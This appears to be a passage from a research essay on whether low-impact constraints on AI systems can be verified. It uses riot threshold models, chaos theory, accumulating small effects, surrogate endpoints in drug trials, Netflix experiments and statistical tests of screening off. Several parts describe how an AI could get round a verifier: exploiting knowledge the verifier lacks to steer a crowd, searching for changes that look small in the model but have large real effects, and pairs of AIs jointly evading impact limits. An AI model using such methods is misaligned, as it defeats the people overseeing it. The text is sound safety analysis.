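If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else now needs to see at least two rioters before joining, so the riot ends with one person.

This change raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51 and cuts the number of rioters from 100 to 1. You couldn't tell the two crowds apart by surveying their general mood. $L$ is finite here, since raising one person's threshold by one reduces the number of rioters by 99, but it grows with the size of the crowd. With a million people and thresholds from 0 to 999,999, the same change would prevent 999,999 people from rioting.

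Granovetter chose these thresholds to make a point, and real ones surely don't line up so neatly. But a single such case is a counterexample to the continuity premise. An AI that moderates a discussion forum might make one user slightly more hesitant, and a model that tracks average sentiment would show almost no change.

### Comparing probabilities instead of histories

The main reply is that these examples compare single histories, when we should compare probability distributions. Armstrong and Levinstein make this reply with their case of the AI whose breakfast swings an election by one vote. Suppose the best forecast of Alice's margin before the election is a bell curve centered on a tie, with a standard deviation of 1,000 votes. Moving one vote from Bob to Alice shifts the margin by 2 and raises her chance of winning by about 0.08 percentage points. The breakfast decides the election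 in the history where it is that close, but it barely changes the probability distribution.

The same reply works for the crowd. Suppose nobody can know the thresholds, and each person's is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99, independently of the others. If the AI raises one person's threshold by 1, that threshold becomes equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.01, so by the data-processing inequality, the change can't alter the probability of any event in the riot by more than 1 percentage point. The AI may still have prevented a riot of 100 people in a given case, but its change was about as likely to make no difference as any other small change.

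Lorenz's finite horizon can even make the probabilities of outcomes less sensitive to small changes. Valadão and colleagues report that in simplified models of turbulence, noise determines which outcome occurs, but the probability of each outcome does not depend on the size of the noise. Eyink and Goldenfeld conclude that forecasts for such systems should give probabilities rather than a single certain future.

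The reply depends on whose probabilities we use. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that if the AI has trouble predicting some outcome, its estimates with and without its own action will be close together, which helps separate inadvertent effects from deliberate ones. But if the AI has worked out who in the crowd has a threshold of 1, while the verifier still treats every threshold as random, the AI can choose whether there will be a riot by what looks to the verifier like a nudge to one unpredictable person. This is the same hidden common cause as in the second premise. Comparing case by case would catch it, but would also count trivial acts, such as eating breakfast, as having large effects.

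### When do averages change smoothly?

Linear response theory, a branch of statistical physics, studies how the long-run statistics of a system change with its parameters. Let $a$ be a parameter and $\langle\phi\rangle_a$ the long-run average of some quantity $\phi$. The system has a linear response if there is a finite number $\chi$ such that, for small changes $h$,

$$\langle\phi\rangle_{a+h} \approx \langle\phi\rangle_a + \chi h,$$

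with an error much smaller than $h$. For small changes, $\chi$ then does the job of a Lipschitz constant, and it can be modest even when individual histories diverge wildly.

For example, suppose a system doubles a number between 0 and 1, keeps only the part after the decimal point, and repeats. Any small difference doubles at every step, so the system is chaotic. If we also add one millionth at each step, the new history looks nothing like the old one after about 20 steps. Yet from almost any starting point, both histories spend a share of their time in each interval equal to its length, such as 30 percent between 0.2 and 0.5. The long-run averages are unchanged, so $\chi = 0$.

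In the 1990s, David Ruelle proved that averages respond smoothly to small changes in a class of chaotic systems called uniformly hyperbolic, where disturbances steadily grow in some directions and shrink in the others. Roughly, a small change to the system affects different histories in different ways, and the growing differences cancel in the average.

In other chaotic systems, a tiny change in a parameter can change the long-run average a lot. The logistic map is a simple model of an animal population. If this year's population is $x$, as a fraction of some maximum, next year's is $r x (1-x)$. At $r = 4$, the population wanders chaotically between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5. Near $r = 3.9603$, it settles into a cycle of four values that average 0.42. Near $r = 3.9903$, it settles into a cycle of five that average 0.34. Some values of $r$ even closer to 4 give longer cycles, with averages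 as close to 0 as you like. So the average jumps at $r = 4$, and no finite $\chi$ exists.

This may matter less in practice, because the population can take an extremely long time to settle into the longer cycles, and a little random noise would knock it out of them. Noise generally makes averages respond more smoothly, and real ecosystems and economies have plenty of it, but how much it helps depends on the system. A developer therefore has to show smoothness for each system, and one who relies on a catch-all needs it even for systems that nobody has listed.

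### Sharp changes in the odds

Noise averages out in a large crowd, so it does not always help. Suppose thresholds are percentages of a very large crowd and follow a bell curve with an average of 25. (Anyone with a threshold of 0 or below riots even if no one else does.) If the standard deviation is 12, about 2 percent start on their own, others join, and the riot stops at about 4 percent of the crowd. If the standard deviation is 12.5, practically everyone riots. Granovetter found this jump too, at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

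The average person's threshold has moved by only about 0.4 percentage points. But in a crowd this large, the size of the riot is almost certain in both cases, so its whole distribution jumps from 4 percent to nearly 100. Comparing probabilities therefore doesn't make the response look smooth. It would for an unpredictable crowd that might be on either side of a tipping point, but this crowd is predictably just below one.

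Even where effects vary smoothly with the modeled variables, someone has to calculate them. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri examined three methods for limiting an AI's side effects, all of which require predicting the consequences of its actions. They argue, without experiments, that uncertainty grows so fast in chaotic, partly observed systems that nobody can carry out these simulations properly. The method that compares the world with one where the AI never acted is affected most, because it has to simulate that world from the beginning.

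Weather forecasters partly address this problem by running many simulations from slightly different starting states. Palmer says they typically run 50, and that a wide spread in the results shows when the atmosphere is hard to predict. A developer could run one such set of simulations with the AI and one without. But with 50 runs in each set, chance alone would often produce a gap of 10 percentage points in the frequency of an event that happens half the time. Detecting a change of 1 point would take tens of thousands of runs, and detecting changes in rare harms would take far more.

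### Butterflies and propaganda

In an exchange about AI-powered persuasion, a reader asked how anyone could specify that an AI must not drive people mad with clever arguments. Dalrymple answered that, unless someone deliberately misused the system, his divergence penalty and the deep uncertainty about human behavior would steer it away from plans that involve propaganda. The reader then asked how the penalty could forbid propaganda while allowing butterfly effects, as it must.

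Comparing probabilities gives a decent answer, because the AI can predict which way propaganda will move opinion but can't predict the direction of most butterfly effects. In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger could alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. The person lifting the finger can't steer these effects.

But this answer needs probabilities, and Dalrymple's proposal models human decisions as a range of possible behaviors without them. If the modeled people might respond to the AI in any way, the worst case is bad for both the breakfast and the propaganda, so the verifier rejects both. If the modeled people never respond to the AI, the verifier accepts both.

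Another reader suggested scoring each plan as if the irrelevant variables had stayed on the course they would take under the status quo. The AI would then gain nothing by controlling them, but it would also have no reason to leave them undisturbed. The designers would also have to know which variables to treat this way.

To distinguish breakfast from propaganda, the model has to include limits on how strongly people respond to different things, with a much tighter limit for fruit than for arguments. These limits assume that small changes in what people encounter have small effects on them, and the world model cannot provide evidence for that assumption.

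## Do small effects stay small when they are repeated or optimized?

If a developer establishes that people respond only weakly to fruit, one breakfast will hardly affect an election. In the earlier example, moving one vote from Bob to Alice raised her chance of winning by about 0.08 percentage points. But a successful AI product makes many breakfasts, and their small effects could add up.

### A thousand breakfasts

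Suppose the forecast is still a tie, with a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, and the AI cooks for 1,000 voters and changes all their votes. If each change is equally likely to favor either candidate, most of the changes cancel out. The margin typically moves by about 63 votes, but nobody knows beforehand which candidate will gain, so Alice's chance of winning stays at 50 percent. If every change favors Alice, the margin moves by 2,000 votes and her chance rises to about 98 percent.

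$n$ changes of size $\varepsilon$ in the same direction add up to $n\varepsilon$. If their directions are random and independent, the typical total is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. For a million changes, these totals are $1{,}000{,}000\,\varepsilon$ and $1{,}000\,\varepsilon$, respectively.

Real changes will usually be part random and part biased, and even a slight bias stops them from canceling out. Suppose each action adds a random change of typical size $\varepsilon$, plus a bias of 1 percent of $\varepsilon$ that is always in the same direction. After 100 actions, the bias adds up to $\varepsilon$ and the random part to about $10\varepsilon$, so a small test would probably miss the bias. After a million actions, the bias adds up to $10{,}000\,\varepsilon$, about ten times as much as the random part.

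Copies of one AI model are likely to share a leaning because they have the same weights, whereas a thousand human cooks would differ in their opinions about apricots. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, point out that a chatbot gives each user a different response but draws all of them from the same distribution. For about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, millions of people talked to one dominant model, GPT-3.5.

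Whether a low-impact constraint limits the total effect of many small actions depends on its baseline. Suppose the baseline is what would happen if the AI did nothing from now on, so the baseline resets before every action. An AI that runs a dam could then raise the river by 1 centimeter a day without exceeding a daily 1-centimeter limit, and the river would be a meter higher after 100 days. If the baseline is instead a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on, the limit applies to the whole meter, but the verifier has to predict that world for as long as the AI runs.

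### A thousand steps at one in a thousand

Harms generally don't cancel the way votes for Alice and Bob can. An AI that injures someone in one city can't make up for it by being careful in another, so the chance of at least one failure keeps growing with repetition, even when the failures are independent.

The guarantee of $(1-p)^n$ from Dalrymple and colleagues, where $p$ limits the chance per step that the world model is wrong, therefore shrinks quickly as the number of steps $n$ grows. For $p = 0.001$:

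| Steps | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

To guarantee 99 percent over a million steps, $p$ would have to be about one in 100 million.

These figures are lower bounds, since a policy can be safe even when the model is wrong. They also assume that the chance of a first error is at most $p$ at every step, whatever happened before. If we know only that each step, taken separately, has a 0.1 percent chance of error, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error could be anywhere from zero, if every run contains exactly one, to 99.9 percent, if all the errors fall in the same 0.1 percent of runs.

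Copies of one model tend to fail together. If a million copies share a mistaken belief about a drug interaction, for example, the belief does no harm until the interaction comes up, and then every copy that encounters it makes the same mistake. Failures are rarer than if the copies erred independently, but much larger. Shared mistakes also make backups less useful. Dalrymple and colleagues note that two redundant components, each with a failure rate of at most $1/n$, have a combined failure rate of at most $1/n^2$ if they fail independently. Two components that each fail one time in a thousand would then fail together one time in a million. If the second is a copy of the first and makes the same mistakes, the combined rate is still one in a thousand.

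The error rate may not stay constant either. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that completes a million test miles without an intervention. That result could stop holding if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. A million cars on the road might cause this change even though the first few wouldn't.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The arithmetic so far assumes that each push works as well as the last and that its effect persists. For persuasion, there is some evidence that small pushes add up to rather little.

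Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

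Part of the explanation may be that people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Someone who brings it up twice in eight weeks receives only two small pushes, not 56. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much covert persuasion ordinary use allows than of whether frequent pushes would accumulate.

Fading also limits how much repeated effects can add up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Suppose an effect fades by a constant percentage each day, so that 40 percent remains after a month. If somebody receives an equal effect every day, the total levels off at about 33 times the size of one effect, because the daily loss then equals the daily gain. Any part that never fades would keep adding up, though, and one follow-up after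 a month isn't enough to show how large that part is.

The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of a chatbot that pushes everyone in the same direction. Its chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so its effects on supporters and opponents of the policy would partly cancel out across the population. If a chatbot that favored the policy raised support among 10 million voters by 1 percentage point, the policy would gain a net 100,000 supporters, which is enough to decide a close referendum.

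Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong persuasion seen in studies has not shown up in the real world. That is decent evidence against dramatic effects, but much weaker evidence against a drift in opinion of a point or so. Such a drift would be hard to distinguish from opinion changes with other causes, especially if almost everyone used the same few chatbots, leaving almost nobody to compare them with.

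### Delve

Changes in vocabulary are easier to trace to ChatGPT than changes in opinion because it used some unusual words especially often. Yakura and colleagues, whose data now run to April 2026, looked for those words in 824,634 podcast episodes that they had screened for unscripted conversation. They compared each word with a mix of words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do, weighted so that the mix's combined frequency tracked the word's own frequency until ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

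Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44 percent higher than the comparison predicted. The increase was about 30 percent in education and business podcasts, and there was none in sports. In the most recent months, the share had fallen to 15 percent below the prediction in science and technology, and it was 35 percent below in a sample of podcasts on all topics. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found a similar rise and fall in scientific papers.

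Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's later models also used it less. So this drift corrected itself, but only after people noticed it. Less conspicuous words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", have stayed above their predicted levels.

We can be quite sure that a chatbot like ChatGPT can change an individual's word choice. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment didn't test whether the habit lasts until the next day, because it was a single session.

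The evidence that ChatGPT changed how the population speaks is good but not conclusive. When Yakura and colleagues reran their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, they found no comparable change, so a long-running trend is an unlikely explanation. However, they can't rule out that ChatGPT also affected the comparison words. Their filter for unscripted speech is about 90 percent accurate, so some speakers may have been reading from notes that ChatGPT helped write.

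Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) are more cautious in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*. In 22 million words from science and technology podcasts, they found that words associated with AI had become about 23 percent more common, compared with 3 percent for their synonyms. The rise in "delve" was not statistically significant in this smaller sample. They leave the cause open, because many of these words were already becoming more common and nobody can observe the same years without ChatGPT. For example, "align" may have become more common because people were talking about aligning AI.

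Written text is worse evidence that people's own vocabulary has changed, since a writer may have pasted in chatbot output. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that AI-associated words became more common in news writing in 26 languages and less common in 8, but pasted text could account for the increases.

ChatGPT very probably changed how some people talk, though it is hard to estimate by how much. The word "delve" is harmless, so no sensible limit on a single conversation would have blocked an answer for containing it. But the combined effect of many conversations was large enough to measure across a population.

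### Ordinary changes and chosen ones

Small changes can combine across several actions, or within one action that changes many variables at once.

Suppose an AI controls 10,000 electric car chargers and adjusts each by 10 watts. If it raises some and lowers others at random, the total load on the grid typically changes by about 1 kilowatt. If it raises all of them, the load changes by 100 kilowatts. Both adjustments are the same size by the usual measure of distance, the square root of the sum of the squares, but the second typically changes the total load about 100 times as much.

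The same holds for any linear response. Let $x$ be a change in $d$ modeled variables, with length $\varepsilon$, and let the effect on some unmodeled variable be $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a list of weights with length $L$. The worst change points in the same direction as $w$ and has an effect of $L\varepsilon$. For a change in a random direction,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot x)^2\big] = \frac{L^2\varepsilon^2}{d}, \qquad \text{so the typical effect is } \frac{L\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}.$$

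With $d = 10{,}000$, the worst change has 100 times the typical effect.

The largest effect in a million random trials would be about 5 times the typical one, which is still only a twentieth of the worst case. But someone who can change one variable at a time and measure the result precisely needs only 10,000 trials to work out $w$, and therefore the worst change.

The earlier bound still holds, because a Lipschitz constant is by definition the worst-case ratio. But a developer might estimate $L$ from ordinary experience, in which nobody was choosing the changes, and give the verifier a value 100 times too small.

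The factor of 100 assumes that ordinary changes are equally likely in every direction, which is rarely true. Drivers all come home in the evening and plug in their cars at the same time, so grid operators already know what happens when demand rises at every charger at once. We can learn from history about dangerous combinations of changes that arise on their own, but little about combinations that would never occur unless something selected them.

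An AI might find such a combination by searching for changes that look small in the model but have large effects outside it. It can do this if it understands the world better than the verifier does and wants an outcome that the constraint is supposed to prevent. For example, it might pick out the one person whose hesitation would stop a riot.

Selection can also exploit a gap by accident. Thompson's evolutionary search kept the circuits that scored well, and some used influences missing from the wiring diagram. Something similar may explain why chatbots overuse "delve". Anderson and colleagues report a widespread belief that chatbots overuse certain words because they were trained on human ratings of their answers, and the raters presumably didn't intend to change how podcasters talk.

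Choosing plans for task success can accidentally enlarge a side effect if the side effect is correlated with success. Suppose a system generates a million plans that all satisfy the constraint and picks the one with the best task score. If scores follow a bell curve, the winner will score about 4.9 standard deviations above average. If a side effect has a correlation of 0.5 with the score, the winning plan's side effect will on average be about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation is zero, the expected side effect is average, however many plans the system considers. Accidental selection is therefore mainly a worry for side effects that help with the task, while a deliberate search can target any side effect.

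Armstrong and Levinstein suggest counting only the changes that somebody could have predicted. This excludes an AI's unpredictable effects on the weather, as they intended, but it could also exclude an effect that selection has made large without anyone foreseeing it. Dalrymple and colleagues would reduce the optimization pressure itself by using specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further.

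### Two AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein worried that several AIs could have a large impact together even if each had a low impact on its own. One of their proposals uses this effect deliberately. A laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, but a single low-impact AI would not aim it, because saving the planet is a big change. The proposal therefore uses two AIs, one to compute the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. Each evaluates its output only for worlds in which the other is switched off. The laser would miss in those worlds anyway, so giving the right coordinate counts as low impact. Both AIs are actually on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

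The trick depends on neither AI finding out about the other. Armstrong and Levinstein expect that if the AIs were robots that could meet, each would have to invent complicated explanations for what it was seeing, and their behavior would become undefined. In AISI's cybersecurity exercise, agents found and used messages from an agent in another run, so keeping AIs unaware of each other may be difficult.

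To prevent unwanted joint effects, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence or outputs of the others. This would plausibly stop an AI from relying on another to complete a harmful plan. But the laser AIs are indifferent in much the same way, and their joint effect is enormous. Indifference also doesn't stop small effects from adding up. A thousand breakfast AIs that ignore each other can still gain Alice a thousand votes.

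Armstrong and Levinstein call this a patch for one particular issue and would much prefer a proof that no further issues exist. They write that repeated patching ends only "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe".

A more direct remedy is to treat all the copies as one AI. If $A$ is their joint policy and the baseline is a world without any of them, the earlier inequalities apply to their combined effect. But if a million copies might all push in the same direction, each can use only a millionth of the total allowance, which may be too little to do anything useful. Somebody also has to know how many copies are running and decide whether another company's AI that tends to push the same way counts toward the total.

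## Can the premises be tested?

A company can count the copies of its AI from its own records, but the premises are harder to check because they concern how the rest of the world responds. The natural way to test them is with an experiment, like a drug trial. For screening off, though, there is a mathematical limit on what the data can show without other assumptions.

### The ninth decimal place

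Suppose a developer has records of many evenings of headphone use, with the AI on for some and off for others. Each record gives the average sound level and how much money the listener gave away that night. If the sound level screens off the AI, then among evenings with the same sound level, the amounts given away should follow the same distribution whether the AI was on or off.

A statistical test flags a violation when the data look inconsistent with screening off. Its false-alarm rate is the chance that it flags a violation when screening off holds, and researchers usually want this rate to be at most 5 percent. Its power is the chance that it flags a violation when screening off fails.

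Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that if the sound level is continuous, no useful test of screening off exists without further assumptions. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent in every possible world where screening off holds, then its chance of raising the alarm is also at most 5 percent in every possible world where screening off fails. The developer could do as well by ignoring the data and sounding the alarm at random one time in twenty. More data doesn't help, because the theorem holds for any number of evenings.

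A number with unlimited decimal places can carry information in places too fine for a test to detect. Suppose the ninth decimal place of the sound level is always even when the AI is on and always odd when it is off. Anyone who knew the exact level would already know whether the AI was on, so learning about the AI would add nothing. Screening off therefore holds in this world, even if the AI persuades listeners to give away their savings every night. But a test that uses only the first eight places can't distinguish this world from one where the AI does the same thing and the ninth place is random. Screening off fails in that second world, and a test that usually detects the failure there will usually report a false one in the first. A test that used the ninth place would have the same problem with the twentieth.

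The world with the telltale digit is absurd, and no developer would worry about it. The theorem only implies that developers have to exclude such worlds on grounds other than the data, and there are some reasonable ways to do that.

One option is to use a boundary variable with only a few possible values. If the world model records loudness as "quiet", "normal" or "loud", the developer can compare evenings with and without the AI at each level and combine the results. Another is to know in advance how likely the AI is to be on at each sound level. An experimenter can arrange this by setting the level first and then tossing a coin to decide whether the AI is on, but old records don't provide this information.

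Shah and Peters's own method relies on smoothness. The developer uses the sound level alone to predict how likely the AI was to be on and, separately, how much money the listener gave away. If the errors in the two predictions are correlated (for example, if listeners gave away more than predicted on evenings when the AI was on more than predicted), the sound level doesn't fully account for the relationship between the AI being on and the amount given away.

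For the false-alarm rate to be right, the product of the two predictions' average squared errors must shrink faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of evenings. With 10,000 evenings, the product should be well below one in 10,000, which the developer could achieve if each average squared error were well below 0.01. Shah and Peters consider this a fairly mild requirement. With one boundary variable, the requirement is met if the two relationships are Lipschitz, so the test of screening off relies on a kind of continuity premise.

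The requirement gets harder to meet as the number of boundary variables grows. Unless the relationships have some simpler structure, at least one of them must be differentiable about half as many times as there are boundary variables. With 20 variables, that is about ten times, and it's hard to see how anyone could be confident that a function describing how people respond to an AI is that smooth.

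The method also misses some leaks. If the AI persuades half the listeners to give away 100 dollars more and the other half 100 dollars less, the errors average to zero and the test detects nothing.

### Regular heartbeats and more deaths

All these tests require data on the unmodeled variable. Medicine has a similar problem, since doctors often rely on a surrogate for years before anyone collects data on the outcome that matters. *PROXIMA* (2026), a paper on measuring how reliable surrogates are, traces the statistical literature on them to Prentice's 1989 criteria, whose central requirement is screening off.

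People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many extra beats. In the 1980s, doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress extra beats, including encainide and flecainide. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats, the surrogate for risk of death, had already decreased on one of the drugs, then randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo.

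Echt and colleagues reported the results for these two drugs in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but 43 patients taking a drug died that way, compared with 16 taking a placebo. The drugs had the intended effect on the surrogate but more than doubled the death rate.

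Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate and patients with a better surrogate do better, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen when the treatment also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. In the trial, the drugs probably affected the heart in ways that didn't show up in the count of extra beats. But the paradox can also occur when the treatment acts only through the surrogate, as in this invented example with 100 patients.

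| Patients | Rhythm without the drug | Deaths without the drug | Rhythm with the drug | Deaths with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with strong hearts | Regular | 0 | Regular | 0 |
| 40 whom the drug doesn't affect | Irregular | 20 | Irregular | 20 |
| 20 whom the drug affects | Irregular | 2 | Regular | 8 |
| All 100 | 40 regular | 22 | 60 regular | 28 |

The drug increases the number of patients with a regular rhythm from 40 to 60. Patients with a regular rhythm die less often than the others, both without the drug (0 percent against 37 percent) and with it (13 percent against 50 percent). But the drug causes six more deaths, because it changes the rhythm only in the 20 patients for whom a regular rhythm is dangerous.

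Screening off fails here because, among patients with a regular rhythm, the death rate is 0 percent without the drug and 13 percent with it. Researchers could discover this in a trial that counted deaths, but if they measured only heart rhythm, they would conclude that the drug worked.

The designers of the real trial knew they had to count deaths. A catch-all constraint is supposed to protect against harms that nobody has thought of counting, so its developers can't run an equivalent trial for every such harm.

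### Two hundred experiments at Netflix

The closest thing to a large test of this premise on deployed algorithms comes from Netflix. Like most online companies, it tests changes on randomly chosen groups of users. Short experiments are cheaper, but results from the first two weeks can be misleading because users sometimes click more on anything new and then tire of it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, studied 200 past experiments with personalization algorithms, which contained 1,098 test groups. For each group, they used the first 14 days of data to predict the average outcome over 63 days. They assumed that the company launches a change if its effect is positive and statistically significant, and checked whether the prediction would have led to the same decision as the full 63 days of data.

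Launch decisions based on the prediction matched those based on the 63-day results about 95 percent of the time. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the prediction, 79 percent also passed at 63 days. Of all the changes that passed at 63 days, 65 percent would have been launched based on the prediction. No change with a significantly negative 63-day effect would have been launched based on the prediction.

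The 95 percent agreement is less impressive because most changes to an algorithm aren't worth launching. Together, these figures imply that only about one change in ten passed at 63 days, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the full data about 90 percent of the time. It is more relevant to safety that none of the recommended launches were harmful, but there were only about 90 of them.

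Missing a third of the good changes may not matter much to Netflix. Zhang and colleagues point out that limiting experiments to two weeks could let the company run up to four times as many, and that running about 53 percent more would make up for the misses. But a developer who missed a third of an AI's harmful effects could not make up for it by testing more AIs.

The result is still evidence that a surrogate can work across hundreds of changes to a deployed algorithm, but the case was favorable. The surrogate was an early measurement of the same quantity as the outcome, whereas sound level and savings are different quantities. The prediction models were also trained on data from the same users before the experiment, or from another experiment in the same part of the product.

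Later work at Netflix took into account that such evidence may not apply to different kinds of experiments. To evaluate a new metric, *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) used 123 past experiments, chosen because they resembled the future experiments that the metric was meant to inform. These experiments tested changes within the product that aimed to increase engagement, such as better recommendations.

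*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry practice, lists cases where surrogates like Netflix's may do badly, including new products, radical changes to existing ones, and outcomes that are rare, one-time events, such as travel bookings. A new AI system is often a radical change, and the harms people most want to prevent are mostly rare events. An AI could also take actions that no past experiment included, and nobody would know whether the surrogate works for those.

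An average can also hide a group for which the surrogate fails, so *PROXIMA* scores a surrogate separately in different segments of users. This would help with the 20 patients in the table if doctors had recorded whatever made them different.

### Holding the loudness fixed

A developer can test for the leak more directly by holding the boundary variables fixed and varying the AI. For the headphones, the developer could fix the sound level at 60 decibels and toss a coin to decide whether each listener hears the AI or an ordinary weather forecast. The developer would then measure quantities deliberately left out of the model, such as the listener's bank transfers, the messages they send that evening and their pulse.

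If there is no bypass route, the coin should make no difference to any of these. A clear difference would refute the premise.

Epidemiologists call such quantities negative controls and use them to detect hidden bias. In 2006, Lisa Jackson and colleagues found that older people who had gotten a flu shot were much less likely to die than those who hadn't, even before flu season began. The vaccine couldn't have prevented flu deaths before flu was circulating, so healthier people must have been more likely to get the shot.

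The subliminal learning experiments were a test of this kind. The researchers found the leak because they knew which trait they had given the teacher, but a developer looking for unknown effects doesn't know which trait to test for.

What if nothing happens? Suppose the AI has 3,000 independent conversations at 60 decibels and none of the listeners gives away their savings. If the true frequency were $p$, the chance of seeing no cases would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

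$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.001.$$

So the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the frequency is at most about one in a thousand. When no cases occur, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. For the 90 or so launches at Netflix, it is about 3 percent, even if we treat the launches as independent. To reach the threshold of one in ten thousand in Dalrymple's sample specification, a developer would need about 30,000 trials with no cases.

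These limits apply only to the quantities the developer watched and the conditions of the trials. We can't learn much about a child or a recently bereaved person from 3,000 conversations with healthy adults. If the same ten people had all 3,000 conversations, the test would be closer to ten independent trials than to 3,000. The leak $\delta$ is also a maximum over all values of the boundary variables, including values that occur once in a million evenings and so probably never occurred in the test.

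Watching more quantities helps, but it also produces more false alarms. If the developer watches 1,000 unaffected quantities with a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each, about 50 will trigger false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce these, but the developer would miss more small effects.

A developer choosing which quantities to test is likely to think of ones that resemble those already in the model. It would be better to let outsiders choose, or to draw quantities at random from a large catalogue. If the test finds no effect on any of 300 randomly drawn quantities, then by the same arithmetic the AI probably affects at most 1 percent of the catalogue, assuming the test would have detected an effect. This would not test for harms missing from the catalogue.

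A test that fixes the boundary variables also can't detect a hidden common cause, as with the clamped switch earlier. The headphone experiment could miss the AI that turns the volume up when the listener steps off the curb, because the AI can't choose when to be loud during the experiment. To detect this, a developer has to run a second experiment in which the AI controls the volume as it normally would.

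### No measured ceiling

Continuity looks easier to test, since a developer can change a boundary variable a little and measure the response. If driving 1 kilometer per hour faster past a pedestrian splashes 0.2 liters more water on them, then $L$ is at least 0.2. In general, measurements at the boundary values $b_1, \dots, b_n$ show that

$$L \ge \max_{i\ne j}\frac{W\big(K(\cdot\mid b_i),\,K(\cdot\mid b_j)\big)}{d(b_i,b_j)}.$$

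Without further assumptions, no finite set of measurements gives an upper limit on $L$. Suppose the developer measures a splash of 4 liters at 20 kilometers per hour, 6 liters at 30 and 8 liters at 40. These measurements fit a steady increase of 0.2 liters for each additional kilometer per hour. But they also fit a splash that stays at 6 liters from 30 to 35 and then jumps to 8, in which case no finite $L$ exists.

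Measuring at closer intervals narrows the gaps in which a jump could go undetected, but it makes the ratio more sensitive to noise. If each measurement may be off by 0.01 liters and the speeds are only 0.01 kilometers per hour apart, measurement errors alone can produce a ratio of 2, ten times the true value. The number of measurements also grows exponentially with the number of boundary variables. Testing every combination of ten values for each of 20 variables would take $10^{20}$ measurements.

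The developer can again calculate an upper limit on the slope by assuming a limit on how fast it can change. Suppose the slope changes by at most 0.01 for each change of 1 kilometer per hour in speed. If measurements 10 kilometers per hour apart give a slope of 0.2 throughout, the true slope can't exceed 0.3 anywhere between them. The physics of water might justify such an assumption, but there is no comparable theory of how people respond to arguments.

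### Pass marks and search results

People who study performative prediction, where predictions change what they predict, have mostly assumed a Lipschitz constant. For example, if a bank adopts a new credit score formula, applicants may change their habits to get a better score, and the bank's applicants will then differ from the people in its data.

Let $\theta$ be the numbers that define the bank's formula and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of applicants after the bank adopts it. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, assume that for any two formulas,

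$$W\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le L\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert.$$

This condition is called sensitivity, and its constant is written $\varepsilon$. Intuitively, similar decision formulas should bring the bank similar applicants. The condition holds, for example, if applicants' scores follow a bell curve whose center moves in proportion to $\theta$.

Perdomo and colleagues use this assumption to prove that the bank's formula settles down if the bank keeps retraining it on the latest applicants and $L$ is small enough compared with how strongly the bank's loss function curves. Because they start from the assumption, their theorem isn't evidence that real applicants satisfy it.

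*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) states the further assumption that the same formula always produces the same population, no matter when the bank adopts it or what it used before. This excludes small effects that accumulate slowly, such as chatbot users gradually picking up a word.

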